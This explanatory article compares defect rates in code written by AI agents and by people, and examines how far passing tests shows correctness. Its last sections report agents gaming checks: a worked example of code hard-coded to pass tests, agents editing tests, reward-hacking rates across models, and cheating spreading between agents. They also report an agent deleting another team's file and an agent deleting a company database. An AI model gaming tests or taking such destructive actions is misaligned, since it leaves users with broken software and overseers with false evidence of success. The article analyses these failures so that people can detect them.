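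In one study, researchers gave 13 Python exercises to five OpenAI models, 60 times each, using the text from the websites where the exercises appeared. Some replies contained the answer to the puzzle but no program. A person would probably have understood that the exercise called for code, but a model may need to be told. Other replies contained programs that tried to open a file that wasn't there, such as `password.txt`. Failures like these reflect the instructions as well as the models' ability to program.

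About two-thirds of the models' attempts gave the right output, compared with all of the human programs. But the human programs were published solutions, many from the top of a contest's leaderboard, and people rarely publish versions that didn't work. Egli and Balebako point out this bias. They also mention an earlier comparison in which one person wrote all the human programs for 72 tasks. Programmers vary so much that one person's results are weak evidence about other programmers.

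The order of the checks can also mislead. Egli and Balebako looked for security problems only in programs that gave the right output. This is reasonable, since nobody would knowingly use a broken program, but it means they compared all of the human programs with only the two-thirds of the models' programs that worked.

### Three checks on the same C++ programs

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test. Its collection, VulBench-CPP, contains 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming contest tasks. Three models with public weights (Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of them, up to three per model for each task. People wrote the other 1,695 for the same tasks, at most two per task.

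C++ lets a faulty program read or overwrite memory that it shouldn't touch, which can corrupt data or let an attacker in. The researchers ran the contests' public tests where available and looked for unsafe code in three other ways. Static analysis examines the code without running it and warns about suspicious patterns. Sanitizers are checks the compiler adds to a program to report certain errors, such as a write outside a list, when they happen during a test. A bounded model checker translates the program into logical formulas and searches for any input that would break a safety rule, but follows each loop for only a limited number of rounds, here ten.

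| Check | Flagged model programs | Flagged human programs | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Static analysis (cppcheck)** | 34% to 46%, depending on the model | 45% | 0.68 |
| **Sanitizers, of programs that compiled** | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 |
| **Bounded model checker, of programs it could decide** | 57% | 60% | 0.75 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio above 1 means the check was more likely to flag a model's program than a person's. For the sanitizers, the raw ratio is nearly 4. It falls to 2.15 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03) after the researchers adjust for differences between tasks and for how many tests each program passed. Longer programs attract more static analysis warnings, and after adjustment for length, static analysis favours the models.

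So people's code does better than the models' code under the sanitizers but worse under the model checker. The two checks mostly flag different programs. Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker flagged 1,280, but only 120 programs appear in both groups.

Two of Gemma's programs show why. One contains a loop that runs while `d < n - 1`. If `n is the most negative number an `int` can hold, subtracting 1 overflows, and the model checker reported this. The sanitizers found nothing, since no public test uses that number. The other counts the rounds of a loop, and for some large inputs the count passes two billion and overflows. The sanitizers caught this in three of the eight tests. The model checker stopped following the loop after ten rounds and reported no violation.

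The sanitizers can therefore miss errors that the tests don't trigger, while the model checker can report errors that would need an input the contest rules out. The checker flagged 2,058 programs, 1,261 of them for arithmetic overflow. At first it couldn't process 90% of the human programs, mainly because of one line that contest programmers like to use as a shortcut. Even after the researchers edited the programs to get round this, it produced a result for only 40% of all programs (59% of the human ones and 33% to 39% of each model's).

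The sanitizer result is the better evidence of whose code misbehaves when it runs, because every program it flagged actually went wrong on a test. It is still weak evidence about today's agents. The three models are far behind the best of late 2026, and Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about leading models. Each model also wrote its programs in a single attempt, without compiling or running anything, whereas an agent could have read the error messages and tried again.

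The contest's judges had already accepted the human programs, however, so people's failed attempts are missing. Comparing only programs that passed every public test removes some of this advantage and reverses the result. The sanitizers flagged 14 of 764 such model programs (1.8%) and 27 of 748 human ones (3.6%). These numbers are small, and only 19% of the models' tested programs passed every public test, perhaps mostly on easier tasks. But a customer who rejects code that fails its tests would choose from this group, in which the models did no worse than people.

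### Warnings in half a million functions

The largest comparisons rely on static analysis alone. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, presented at the software reliability conference ISSRE, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took 507,044 Python and Java functions from public projects and had three models complete each one from its description and first line. Analysis tools then checked all four versions of each function for defects and security weaknesses. The table gives the share of functions with at least one warning.

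| Author | Python, defects | Python, security | Java, defects | Java, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 55% | 5.6% | 34% | 3.0% |
| **ChatGPT (GPT-3.5)** | 39% | 8.0% | 35% | 8.2% |
| **DeepSeek-Coder** | 61% | 8.0% | 70% | 19.6% |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder** | 62% | 5.7% | 27% | 6.1% |

A "defect" here means code that breaks one of an analysis tool's rules. Nobody ran the functions to see whether they worked. Nearly half of the warnings about human Python code are for using parts of a class that its author marked as internal, which experienced programmers often do on purpose. One of the most common warnings about the models' code was for an input that the function never uses, which may be harmless or may mean that the code leaves out part of what was requested.

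Egli and Balebako also object that the models and the people had different tasks. The people wrote each function as part of a project, while the models saw only a short description of the result. The defect columns are therefore weak evidence about who makes more mistakes. The security columns are more consistent, since code from all three models drew more warnings than human code in both languages, although Qwen's margin in Python is tiny.

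*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), an extended version of the study, adds C, where the result for the most serious security warnings is reversed. People's functions had 13,565 of these warnings, while each model's had between 5,941 and 11,491, mostly because people wrote more code that could overrun a block of memory.

The extension also tests a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. The researchers picked 600 functions on which at least two of the older models had drawn the same type of warning. Claude had caught up with people on ordinary defects, with 933 warnings in total against 947 for the human versions, but not on security. Security warnings appeared in 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human ones, with the clearest gap in Python (28.0% against 15.5%). The comparison may be unfair to Claude, because the researchers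 chose functions on which other models had done badly.

### What happens after a merge

Tests on isolated functions leave out review, maintenance and the other work of a real project. Open-source projects provide some evidence about this work because their records of changes are public. A contributor proposes a change in a pull request, maintainers decide whether to merge it, and many agents leave a mark that identifies their work.

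Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked how often merged changes needed repair. For each change, they looked for a fix to at least one of the same files within the next 30 days. They then used a language model to judge whether the fix corrected something the original change had introduced. The model's judgements agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as two people agreed with each other.

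Of 2,012 agent changes, 3.68% needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is the most direct field evidence that agents' merged changes contain more faults, though only 74 agent changes and 95 human ones needed fixing. Lighter review could also explain part of the difference. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review.

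Two other studies suggest the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that caused the bugs, and found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain such a change. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), which covers more than 60 million bug fixes, looked at the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. For three agents, it found that each had made a smaller share of these changes than of all changes.

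Both results have a weakness. The larger study counted only fixes made by people, but in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent, so leaving those out will make agents look better than they are. The other study identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" or "resolve" in their descriptions. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found that a similar method scored 0.38 for agreement with human judgement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while language models scored about 0.7.

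Revert rates don't clearly show whether agents make more mistakes than people either. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports that the results varied by agent, and that projects reverted changes by one agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than human changes. Projects also revert sound work when their plans change, so reverts are an imperfect sign of faults, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) acknowledges.

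Some researchers instead measure how long code lasts before anybody modifies it. Rahman and colleagues did this for 854,139 lines from 215 projects and repeated the analysis in 88 ways to see which results held up. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that Devin's code lasted less time than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, only 3 did.

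Long-lasting code isn't necessarily good code. Its defects may simply not have come to light, a possibility that *Will It Survive?* (2026) also raises.

Rahman and colleagues summarise the most recent data, from a study by Xia and Miller that followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' lines disappeared at about the same rate as people's, but were changed to correct defects about 1.5 times as often. That is close to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' figure, although Rahman and colleagues found that such a result can depend on how researchers decide what counts as a correction.

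On balance, agents' merged changes seem to need somewhat more repair than people's. The difference is small compared with the roughly threefold gap in defects among Simula's four contractors. It may also be out of date, since the agents that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied worked between December 2024 and July 2025. Accidents such as the deletion of PocketOS's database can't provide a newer error rate, because calculating one also requires a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

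### One agent, many error rates

An average for agents is of limited use to a particular team, because the same agents can be good at one job and poor at another. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

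If a team's work were 90% monitoring and 10% serving code, these rates would give it an overall success rate of 74%. If the proportions were reversed, the rate would be 30%. Neither figure shows how agents compare with people, who may also find serving code harder. The rates also come from OpenAI measuring its own agents on its own work.

In Egli and Balebako's small trial, the choice of exercise also explained about four times as much of the variation in correctness as the choice of model, though this is partly because there were 13 exercises and only five models. A team would learn more from trying an agent on twenty of the team's own past tasks than from a published average.

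### Half the error rate, more defects

Even if an agent makes fewer mistakes per line than a person, a project that uses it can end up with more defects because it produces more code. Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines a year with one defect per 1,000 lines, or 10 defects in total. If it adopts an agent with half that defect rate and produces 50,000 lines a year, it will have 25 defects. The agent would need one-fifth of the team's original rate to keep the total at 10.

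Limited review time makes this worse. If reviewers can still read only 10,000 lines a year and find every defect in what they read, they now catch about 5 of the 25 defects, whereas they used to catch all 10. The other 20 or so are in code nobody has read.

More defects may be acceptable if the extra code provides features that users want, but they bring no benefit if the agent needs more lines for the same result. The older models in Improta and colleagues' study wrote functions about half as long as people's, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote functions 79% to 99% as long, depending on the language. So agents don't necessarily write longer code than people, at least for single functions.

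The size of code changes also complicates comparisons between agents. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, looked for new quality problems in 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Some agents appeared to introduce many more problems than others, but the differences largely disappeared after adjusting for how much code each had changed. The number of problems per line changed is a fairer way to compare agents or people, but the total matters more to those who use and maintain the software.

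### The same mistake in many places

Even with the same error rate, agents and people can also carry different risks if the agents repeat the same mistakes. Suppose 100 companies each need a login page, and each page has a 1% chance of a certain security hole. If 100 programmers make their mistakes independently, on average one company will have the hole. If all the companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it makes this mistake every time, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that no company has the hole and a 1% chance that all 100 do. An attacker who found the hole could then break into all of them in the same way.

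Human mistakes aren't independent either. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the experiment with 27 student programmers that Anda and colleagues describe in 1986. They ran all 27 versions of the program on a million random inputs, and at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of them. If the mistakes had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have produced only about 130 such cases. The students had worked separately, so the versions probably failed together because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

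Models have more in common than those students did. Developers train them on much of the same public code, and every copy of a given model has identical weights. Improta and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that even models from different companies share weaknesses. They selected 600 functions on which at least two older models had shared a type of defect or weakness. Claude Opus 4.8 had played no part in the selection, but its code triggered a warning of the same type on 62.8% of the functions.

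That figure probably overstates how far the models' mistakes coincide. The defect types are broad categories, such as "faulty validation or error handling", so two programs can have quite different faults of the same type. People's versions of these functions also produced many warnings, which suggests that some of the functions are easy to get wrong, whoever writes them. Similarly, security warnings in Egli and Balebako's trial clustered by exercise, and the few in human code seemed to be of the kinds that models often produced. The invented package names that five recent models had in common are stronger evidence of shared mistakes, because an exact name is much less likely to recur by coincidence.

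An advantage of shared mistakes is that once somebody finds a fault that a model tends to produce, other users of that model can search their own code for it. They couldn't do this with a mistake that only one programmer makes.

If a team uses a second agent to review the first one's work and both run on the same model, the reviewer may miss a fault for the same reason the first agent introduced it. A model from another company is a better choice for the reviewer, though not a fully independent one.

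### Different causes and what to look for

In *Architectures of Error*, the artificial intelligence researcher Chacón Sartori (2025) argues that human and model errors have different underlying causes. In this account, people make mistakes because they forget things, get tired, misunderstand a colleague or underestimate a risk, and they sometimes write harmful code on purpose. A model's mistakes come from statistical patterns in its training text and from the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. It may copy an insecure habit common in public code, or write a function that looks right by itself but conflicts with the rest of the project. Chacón Sartori concludes that engineers can't evaluate a model's code with the assumptions they use for a person's.

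The paper calls the source of model errors "artificial-stochastic", which overstates the role of chance. In one of its own examples, somebody preparing the training data replaces C++'s usual printing command, `cout`, with Python's `print`. The model would learn the wrong command and use it consistently, so the error wouldn't be random. Parts of the argument are also out of date. Chacón Sartori wrote in May 2025 that models can't signal that they don't know something, but agents now sometimes stop to ask for clarification.

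There is better evidence that the errors differ in kind. In VulBench-CPP, the sanitizers found overflows about eight times as often in the models' programs as in people's, and writes beyond the end of a block of memory about ten times as often. Reads outside a list were more common in the human programs. Improta and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's Python functions had six times as many warnings for command injection as the human versions. In command injection, an attacker adds their own commands to an operating system command that the program builds from user-supplied text.

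An automatic check such as a sanitizer reports an overflow the same way whether a tired programmer or a language model wrote the line. The cause of an error matters more when choosing a remedy. A programmer who made a slip late at night may well spot it the next morning. A model that learned an insecure habit will probably repeat it in a new session, so somebody or something else should review its code. Agents that cheat on their tests are a different problem, because reading their reports more carefully won't help if the reports are false.

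The cause also affects where a reviewer should look, and that changes from model to model. Improta and colleagues advise reviewers of generated code to watch for unused inputs, leftover debugging code, missing checks and passwords written into the program. Much of that advice is based on the older models. Claude Opus 4.8's mix of ordinary defects was already close to people's, but its Python functions still had 26 warnings for command injection, compared with 8 for the human versions. A team that keeps a checklist for agents' code would have to revise the list when it changes models, preferably using a record of the faults it has found.

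Code complexity is a poor guide to defects, whether people or AI wrote the code, although it is traditionally treated as a warning sign. Improta and colleagues found that complex functions had more defects mainly because they were longer. For human-written Java code, the correlation between the number of branches and the number of defects fell from about 0.49 to 0.13 after they controlled for length.

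The history of a change may be more useful. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' changes within the same project, controlling for the number of files changed. A change that took ten times as many commits, or saved steps, before the merge had about six times the odds of needing a fix afterwards. A reviewer with time to check only some of an agent's work could start with the changes that took the most commits.

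## What passing tests shows about correctness

Reviewers can read only part of what agents write, so teams rely on automated tests for much of the rest. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right one. The right result comes from what engineers call a test oracle, such as a programmer who worked it out by hand, an older program that does the same job, or a rule like "the output must be in ascending order".

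A failed test shows that either the program or the test is wrong. A pass is harder to interpret because some faulty programs also pass.

### Faulty programs that get through

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs and 200 of them (20%) are faulty. If the tests catch 90% of the faulty programs and pass every correct one, the team accepts 800 correct programs and 20 faulty ones. About 2.4% of the accepted programs are then faulty.

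This is the formula from the comparison with mobile networks at work. With p for the share of programs that are faulty and d for the chance that the tests catch a faulty one, the faulty share of accepted programs is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

The top of the fraction is the faulty programs that pass, and the bottom is everything that passes.

A better agent with worse tests gives almost the same figure, 2.6% with p = 5% and d = 50%. But the tests would reject 18% of the first agent's programs and only 2.5% of the second's, so a low rejection rate can come from weak tests as easily as from good code.

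Most teams know neither p, the share of programs the agent gets wrong, nor d, the share of those that the tests catch. They see only the share of programs that fail, which is p × d. A rejection rate of 18% could mean that the agent gets 20% of its programs wrong and the tests catch 90% of those, in which case 2.4% of the accepted programs are faulty. It could also mean that the agent gets 36% wrong and the tests catch half of those, in which case 22% of the accepted programs are faulty. To know how likely an accepted program is to be correct, a team needs a separate estimate of how good its tests are.

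### Retrying until the tests pass

An agent usually gets another attempt when its program fails. If it retries until all 1,000 tasks have a passing program, the team has 1,000 accepted programs instead of 820. If the attempts are independent, the faulty share stays at 2.4%, so the number of faulty programs rises from 20 to about 24.

The chance that the tests reject two faulty programs and then accept a third faulty one is (pd)² × p(1 − d). Adding up the chances of accepting a faulty program for every possible number of attempts gives p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). This is the same as the original formula because 1 − pd equals p(1 − d) + 1 − p.

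Attempts at the same task are not independent, however, because some tasks are harder than others. The imaginary agent with ten tasks always solves six of them, solves two half the time and never solves the last two. If the tests catch 90% of its wrong programs, retrying has these effects on average:

| Attempts allowed | Accepted programs | Faulty ones among them | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
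| **One** | 7.3 | 0.3 | 4% |
| **Up to three** | 8.4 | 0.7 | 8% |
| **Until the tests pass** | 10 | 2.2 | 22% |

The agent never writes a correct program for the two impossible tasks, but one in ten of its wrong programs passes the tests, so with enough attempts each task ends in a faulty program that passes. A pass on the ninth attempt should therefore be trusted less than a pass on the first. Similarly, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' changes with many commits needed more repair, although commits and attempts are not quite the same.

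Limiting retries helps, and so would an agent that declined tasks it was unlikely to solve. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that declines such tasks. They define H@k as the chance that k attempts at a task are all wrong, which is 1 minus pass@k. The system has a model write several programs and tests for the task, runs the programs, and groups those that give the same outputs. If no group is large enough, the model declines the task. The researchers set this threshold beforehand, using tasks with known tests.

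On short Python problems, the system's refusals were justified more often than those of the best existing method, by an average of 26.5 percentage points. The system's mathematical guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same pool as the tasks used to set the threshold. Like any method based on agreement, it also misses errors that all the programs share.

### Full coverage and a missed bug

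A test can run a faulty line of code without detecting the fault. Many teams judge their tests by coverage, which is easy to measure but is only the share of the code that the tests execute.

Suppose the shop owner charges 5 euros for shipping and wants orders of 100 euros or more to ship free. An agent writes:

```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 100:
        return 0
    return 5
```

One test checks that shipping on an order of 50 euros costs 5, and another checks that an order of 150 ships free. Together they run every line and take both branches of the `if`, so coverage is 100%. Yet a customer who spends exactly 100 euros is wrongly charged for shipping. A test with an order of 100 would reveal the bug without raising coverage. Tests that ran the function without checking the result would also have 100% coverage.

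Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined the relationship between test coverage and effectiveness in five large software systems. Larger test suites covered more code and detected more faults, but among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was typically low to moderate. A summary for working programmers, published under the same title by It Will Never Work in Theory (2021), concludes that the number of tests has most of the predictive value.

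*Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), a reply by another researcher in the field, points out that the raw relationship between coverage and test effectiveness was strong and weakened only when the test suites compared were of equal size. High coverage is much weaker evidence than it looks, but low coverage is still a bad sign, because no test can find a bug in a line it never runs.

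Inozemtseva and Holmes measured effectiveness by mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in the program and counts how many of them the tests detect. For the shipping function, it might make these five changes, one at a time:

| Change | Do the two tests detect it? |
|---|---|
| **`>` becomes `<`** | Yes |
| **`return 0` becomes `return 1`** | Yes |
| **`return 5` becomes `return 6`** | Yes |
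| **`100` becomes `101`** | No |
| **`>` becomes `>=`** | No |

The tests detect three of the five changes, so the mutation score is 60%, even though coverage is 100%. The last change happens to correct the bug. The tests pass with and without it, so they don't distinguish the correct program from the incorrect one. This undetected change shows the programmer where to add a test.

A mutation score comes much closer to d than coverage does, but it measures the share of planted faults that the tests detect, and an agent's own faults may be different. If the owner had asked for free shipping on domestic orders only and the agent had left that rule out, no small change to the existing lines would reproduce the mistake. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for judging how well a set of test goals represents a given fault and for estimating the chance that tests meeting those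 goals will detect it.

Computing time is the other obstacle. According to Oregon State University's *ICSE 2014*, mutation testing is effective but so computationally demanding and complex that practitioners seldom use it. If a program has 10,000 possible changes and its tests take a minute to run, testing every change takes about a week of computer time. A quicker check is to put back bugs from an agent's earlier work, provided nobody has since written a test for them. If the tests catch 30 out of 50, d is probably nearer to 60% than to 90%.

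### Three billion clean runs

Tests can also use random inputs that resemble real use, which lets a tester estimate directly how often the program fails. The arithmetic is the same as for testing a compiler. After n runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n (3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded). With one failure in n runs, the limit is about 4.7/n.

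At one run per second, the three billion clean runs needed for Pike's requirement would take 95 years on one machine or 35 days on a thousand. If a run fails and somebody repairs the program, the count starts again, because the repaired program is a new one.

Engineers usually count control software's failures per hour of operation, which makes its reliability far harder to establish by testing. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of running without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that, for software on which lives depend, testing can't establish reliability at that level within any practical time.

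The runs also have to use fresh inputs, since a deterministic program that passes a test once will pass it every time. The oracle has to check every result, and nobody can work out three billion right answers by hand. Csmith's users avoided this problem by comparing several compilers, which works only when other programs already do the same job.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

The 3/n limit applies only to inputs that arrive in the same proportions as in the tests. The failure rate r is the share of ordinary uses in which the program fails, and a long series of clean runs shows that this share is small. But an attacker who finds even one input that makes the program fail can send it in every request.

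Suppose the shop's website accepts an order for −1 coats and subtracts the price from the bill. Honest customers never order −1 of anything, so a million ordinary orders go through without a failure, and the limit on r is three in a million. That limit may well be right for honest customers, but it doesn't apply once somebody starts ordering −1 coats several times a day.

The C function from Trail of Bits that adds 1 to a number is a more extreme example of this problem. It overflows for one of the 4.3 billion values that a typical `int` can hold. Three billion random calls would have about a 50% chance of missing that value, but anyone who knows C would try it first.

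Testers who worry about attackers therefore deliberately look for dangerous inputs instead of sampling ordinary use. They try extreme values, malformed files and commands hidden in text fields, and use tools that search for inputs that break a rule. No single tool is enough, since the sanitizers and the model checker flagged mostly different programs in VulBench-CPP.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

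SWE-bench Verified accepts or rejects a patch (a proposed change to a program) based on tests alone. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the test results with the opinions of the projects' maintainers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore treated a 68% approval rate as a full score, so if reviewers approved 34% of a model's patches, the model would score 50%.

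After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some of the patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. A patch can have both faults and still meet its specification, so the rejected half were not necessarily all incorrect. Other patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else, despite passing the tests. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, without the feedback that a human contributor would normally get, so METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

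Maintainers are also imperfect judges. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, cites 2014 research on 659,501 pull requests, in which a contributor's social ties to the maintainers improved the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. METR removed that influence from its comparison by hiding who wrote the code. But a maintainer can miss a bug, and the merged fixes that Cynthia and colleagues studied contained many new quality problems.

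Tests can also reject correct code, contrary to the assumption behind the formula. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 reported problems and found valid patches for only one of the problems. A newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, is much worse. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, based on a review by agents and experienced engineers.

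Many of the broken tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The agent-based review classified weak tests as the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks (about 30), while the engineers put the figure at 9.4% (about 69).

Suppose a share p of programs are faulty and the tests reject a share d of those. If the tests also wrongly reject a share s of correct programs, the faulty share of accepted programs is p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − s)). With p = 20% and d = 90%, increasing s from 0 to 30% raises the faulty share from 2.4% to 3.4%. The bigger problem is probably wasted work, since an agent that already has a correct program may keep changing it until it passes a mistaken test.

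### The C compiler that Claude agents built

A much larger program shows how closely agents' work can follow the tests. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks, over almost 2,000 sessions, and produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

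Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and other feedback. The agents worked without supervision, and he writes that the checks had to be "nearly perfect" or Claude would solve the wrong problem. He used existing collections of compiler tests, including GCC's "torture" suite, and had the agents compile well-known open-source programs. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks on every change.

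The Linux kernel was harder to use as a test, because it either worked or didn't, and a failure gave little idea of where the fault lay. Carlini used GCC as the oracle, with test software that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had probably compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the software recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again to narrow down the fault. This let the agents work on different files at the same time.

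The compiler eventually passed 99% of most test suites. Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that it performed well on correct C programs and very poorly at detecting incorrect ones. Derek Jones has written several industrial compilers and a sentence-by-sentence analysis of the C standard, and he tried it on rarely used features from his book. It coped with those, but it would accept a program that did arithmetic on a whole record of data, or one that contained these two lines in the same function:

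```
int price = 5;
int price = 7;
```

The C standard requires a compiler to report such errors. Programmers depend on these reports to find their mistakes, and a compiler that omits them may turn an invalid program into machine code that does something nobody intended.

Jones's longer review, *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (The Shape of Code, 2026), attributes this to the training data, since most published C code compiles and so contains few such errors. Another possible explanation is the tests. Every check Carlini describes involves compiling a valid program, and he mentions none that required the compiler to reject an invalid one. An agent working only towards those checks could pass them all without ever detecting an error. Both explanations may be right, and giving the agents the free collection of tests Jones mentions for the standard's 80 constraint clauses would be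 a good way to find out.

One of the compiler's optimisations also did nothing. When a program calculates the same expression twice, such as `a * b`, a good compiler produces code that calculates it once and reuses the answer. The new compiler contained code for this optimisation, but the machine code Jones examined still did the calculation twice. A test that checks only a program's results can't detect this failure, because the results are right either way.

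Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, came to a similar view of the design. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he calls the project a milestone but thinks several choices suggest the agents were optimising for the tests, and he doubts the compiler will work well far beyond them. Opus 4.6 is now several generations old, and newer models might do better with the same tests, but they would still get no feedback on anything the tests left out.

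Jones also uses arithmetic to show why Carlini needed such good checks. The compiler has 351 files. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each file right, independently, it would have practically no chance of getting all 351 right at once. If it instead worked on 32 groups of 11 files and tested each group separately, it would have a 31% chance of getting a given group right in one attempt, and a 99% chance of getting it right at least once in 13 attempts.

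The tests still have to pick out the right attempt. If the agents keep the first version of each group that passes, the formula gives these results:

| Faulty groups that the tests catch | Accepted groups that are faulty | Chance that all 32 groups are right |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 18% | 0.2% |
| **99%** | 2.1% | 50% |
| **99.9%** | 0.2% | 93% |

Real files are not independent, and few large programs are free of bugs, whoever writes them. But the table shows that the result depends strongly on the tests when a program has many parts.

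### When the agent sees or writes the tests

So far d has been a fixed property of the tests. This makes sense only if the author writes the program without fitting it to the particular inputs in them. An agent can usually read a project's tests, run them and study the error messages, which helps it find real mistakes but also lets it write something like this:

```
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total == 150 else 5
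```

The function passes both shipping tests but is wrong for almost every large order. The same tests might catch most ordinary mistakes, but they cannot catch a program written specifically to pass them. An agent allowed to edit the tests can pass even more easily by changing the expected result.

If the agent writes the tests itself, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the tests. An agent that takes "100 euros or more" to mean "over 100 euros" will write the faulty function and may well add a test that requires a 5-euro shipping charge on a 100-euro order. The test then passes because of the bug and would fail if anyone fixed the function.

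In the example of 1,000 programs, 200 are faulty. If half of those faults are misreadings that the agent repeats in its tests, and the tests still catch 90% of the others, then all 100 programs with misreadings pass, along with 10 of the other faulty ones. The faulty share of accepted programs is then 110 out of 910, or 12%, five times what it would be if the tests caught 90% of all faults. More tests by the same agent would hardly help, because they would mostly repeat the same misreading.

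Models also write tests that make no sense. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model using a negative n to test a program that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The task doesn't define the result for negative numbers, so one correct program might stop with an error, another return 0 and a third never finish. The researchers built their system to discard tests that make most programs crash or produce widely differing outputs, and found this filter crucial to its performance.

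However, the filter can discard useful tests. Programs can also disagree because the request was unclear, as with the shop owner's duplicate customers, and a test that reveals this is worth showing to the user. Discarding it would leave the request unclear and make the remaining programs look more consistent than they are.

### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking is when an agent passes a task's checks while violating their purpose. How often it happens depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports the highest and lowest rates in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

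| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 4.1% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | 8.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 14.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too wide for that. Cheating here also includes actions unrelated to software tests. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Because Gray Swan designed the scenarios to detect cheating, the rates may not apply to everyday work.

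The instructions agents receive also matter. In an experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents were told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. Many teams give their agents a similar rule.

Vaid's 17 experiments, with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, also showed that cheating spreads. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". This matters for projects like Carlini's, where many agents build on each other's code. A team that catches a cheat should probably remove it from the shared record.

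Even occasional cheating makes passing the tests weaker evidence that a program is correct. In the example with 1,000 programs, the tests caught 180 faulty ones. If the agent responded to one in five of these failures by cheating, 36 more faulty programs would pass, and the faulty share of accepted programs would rise from 2.4% to 6.5%.

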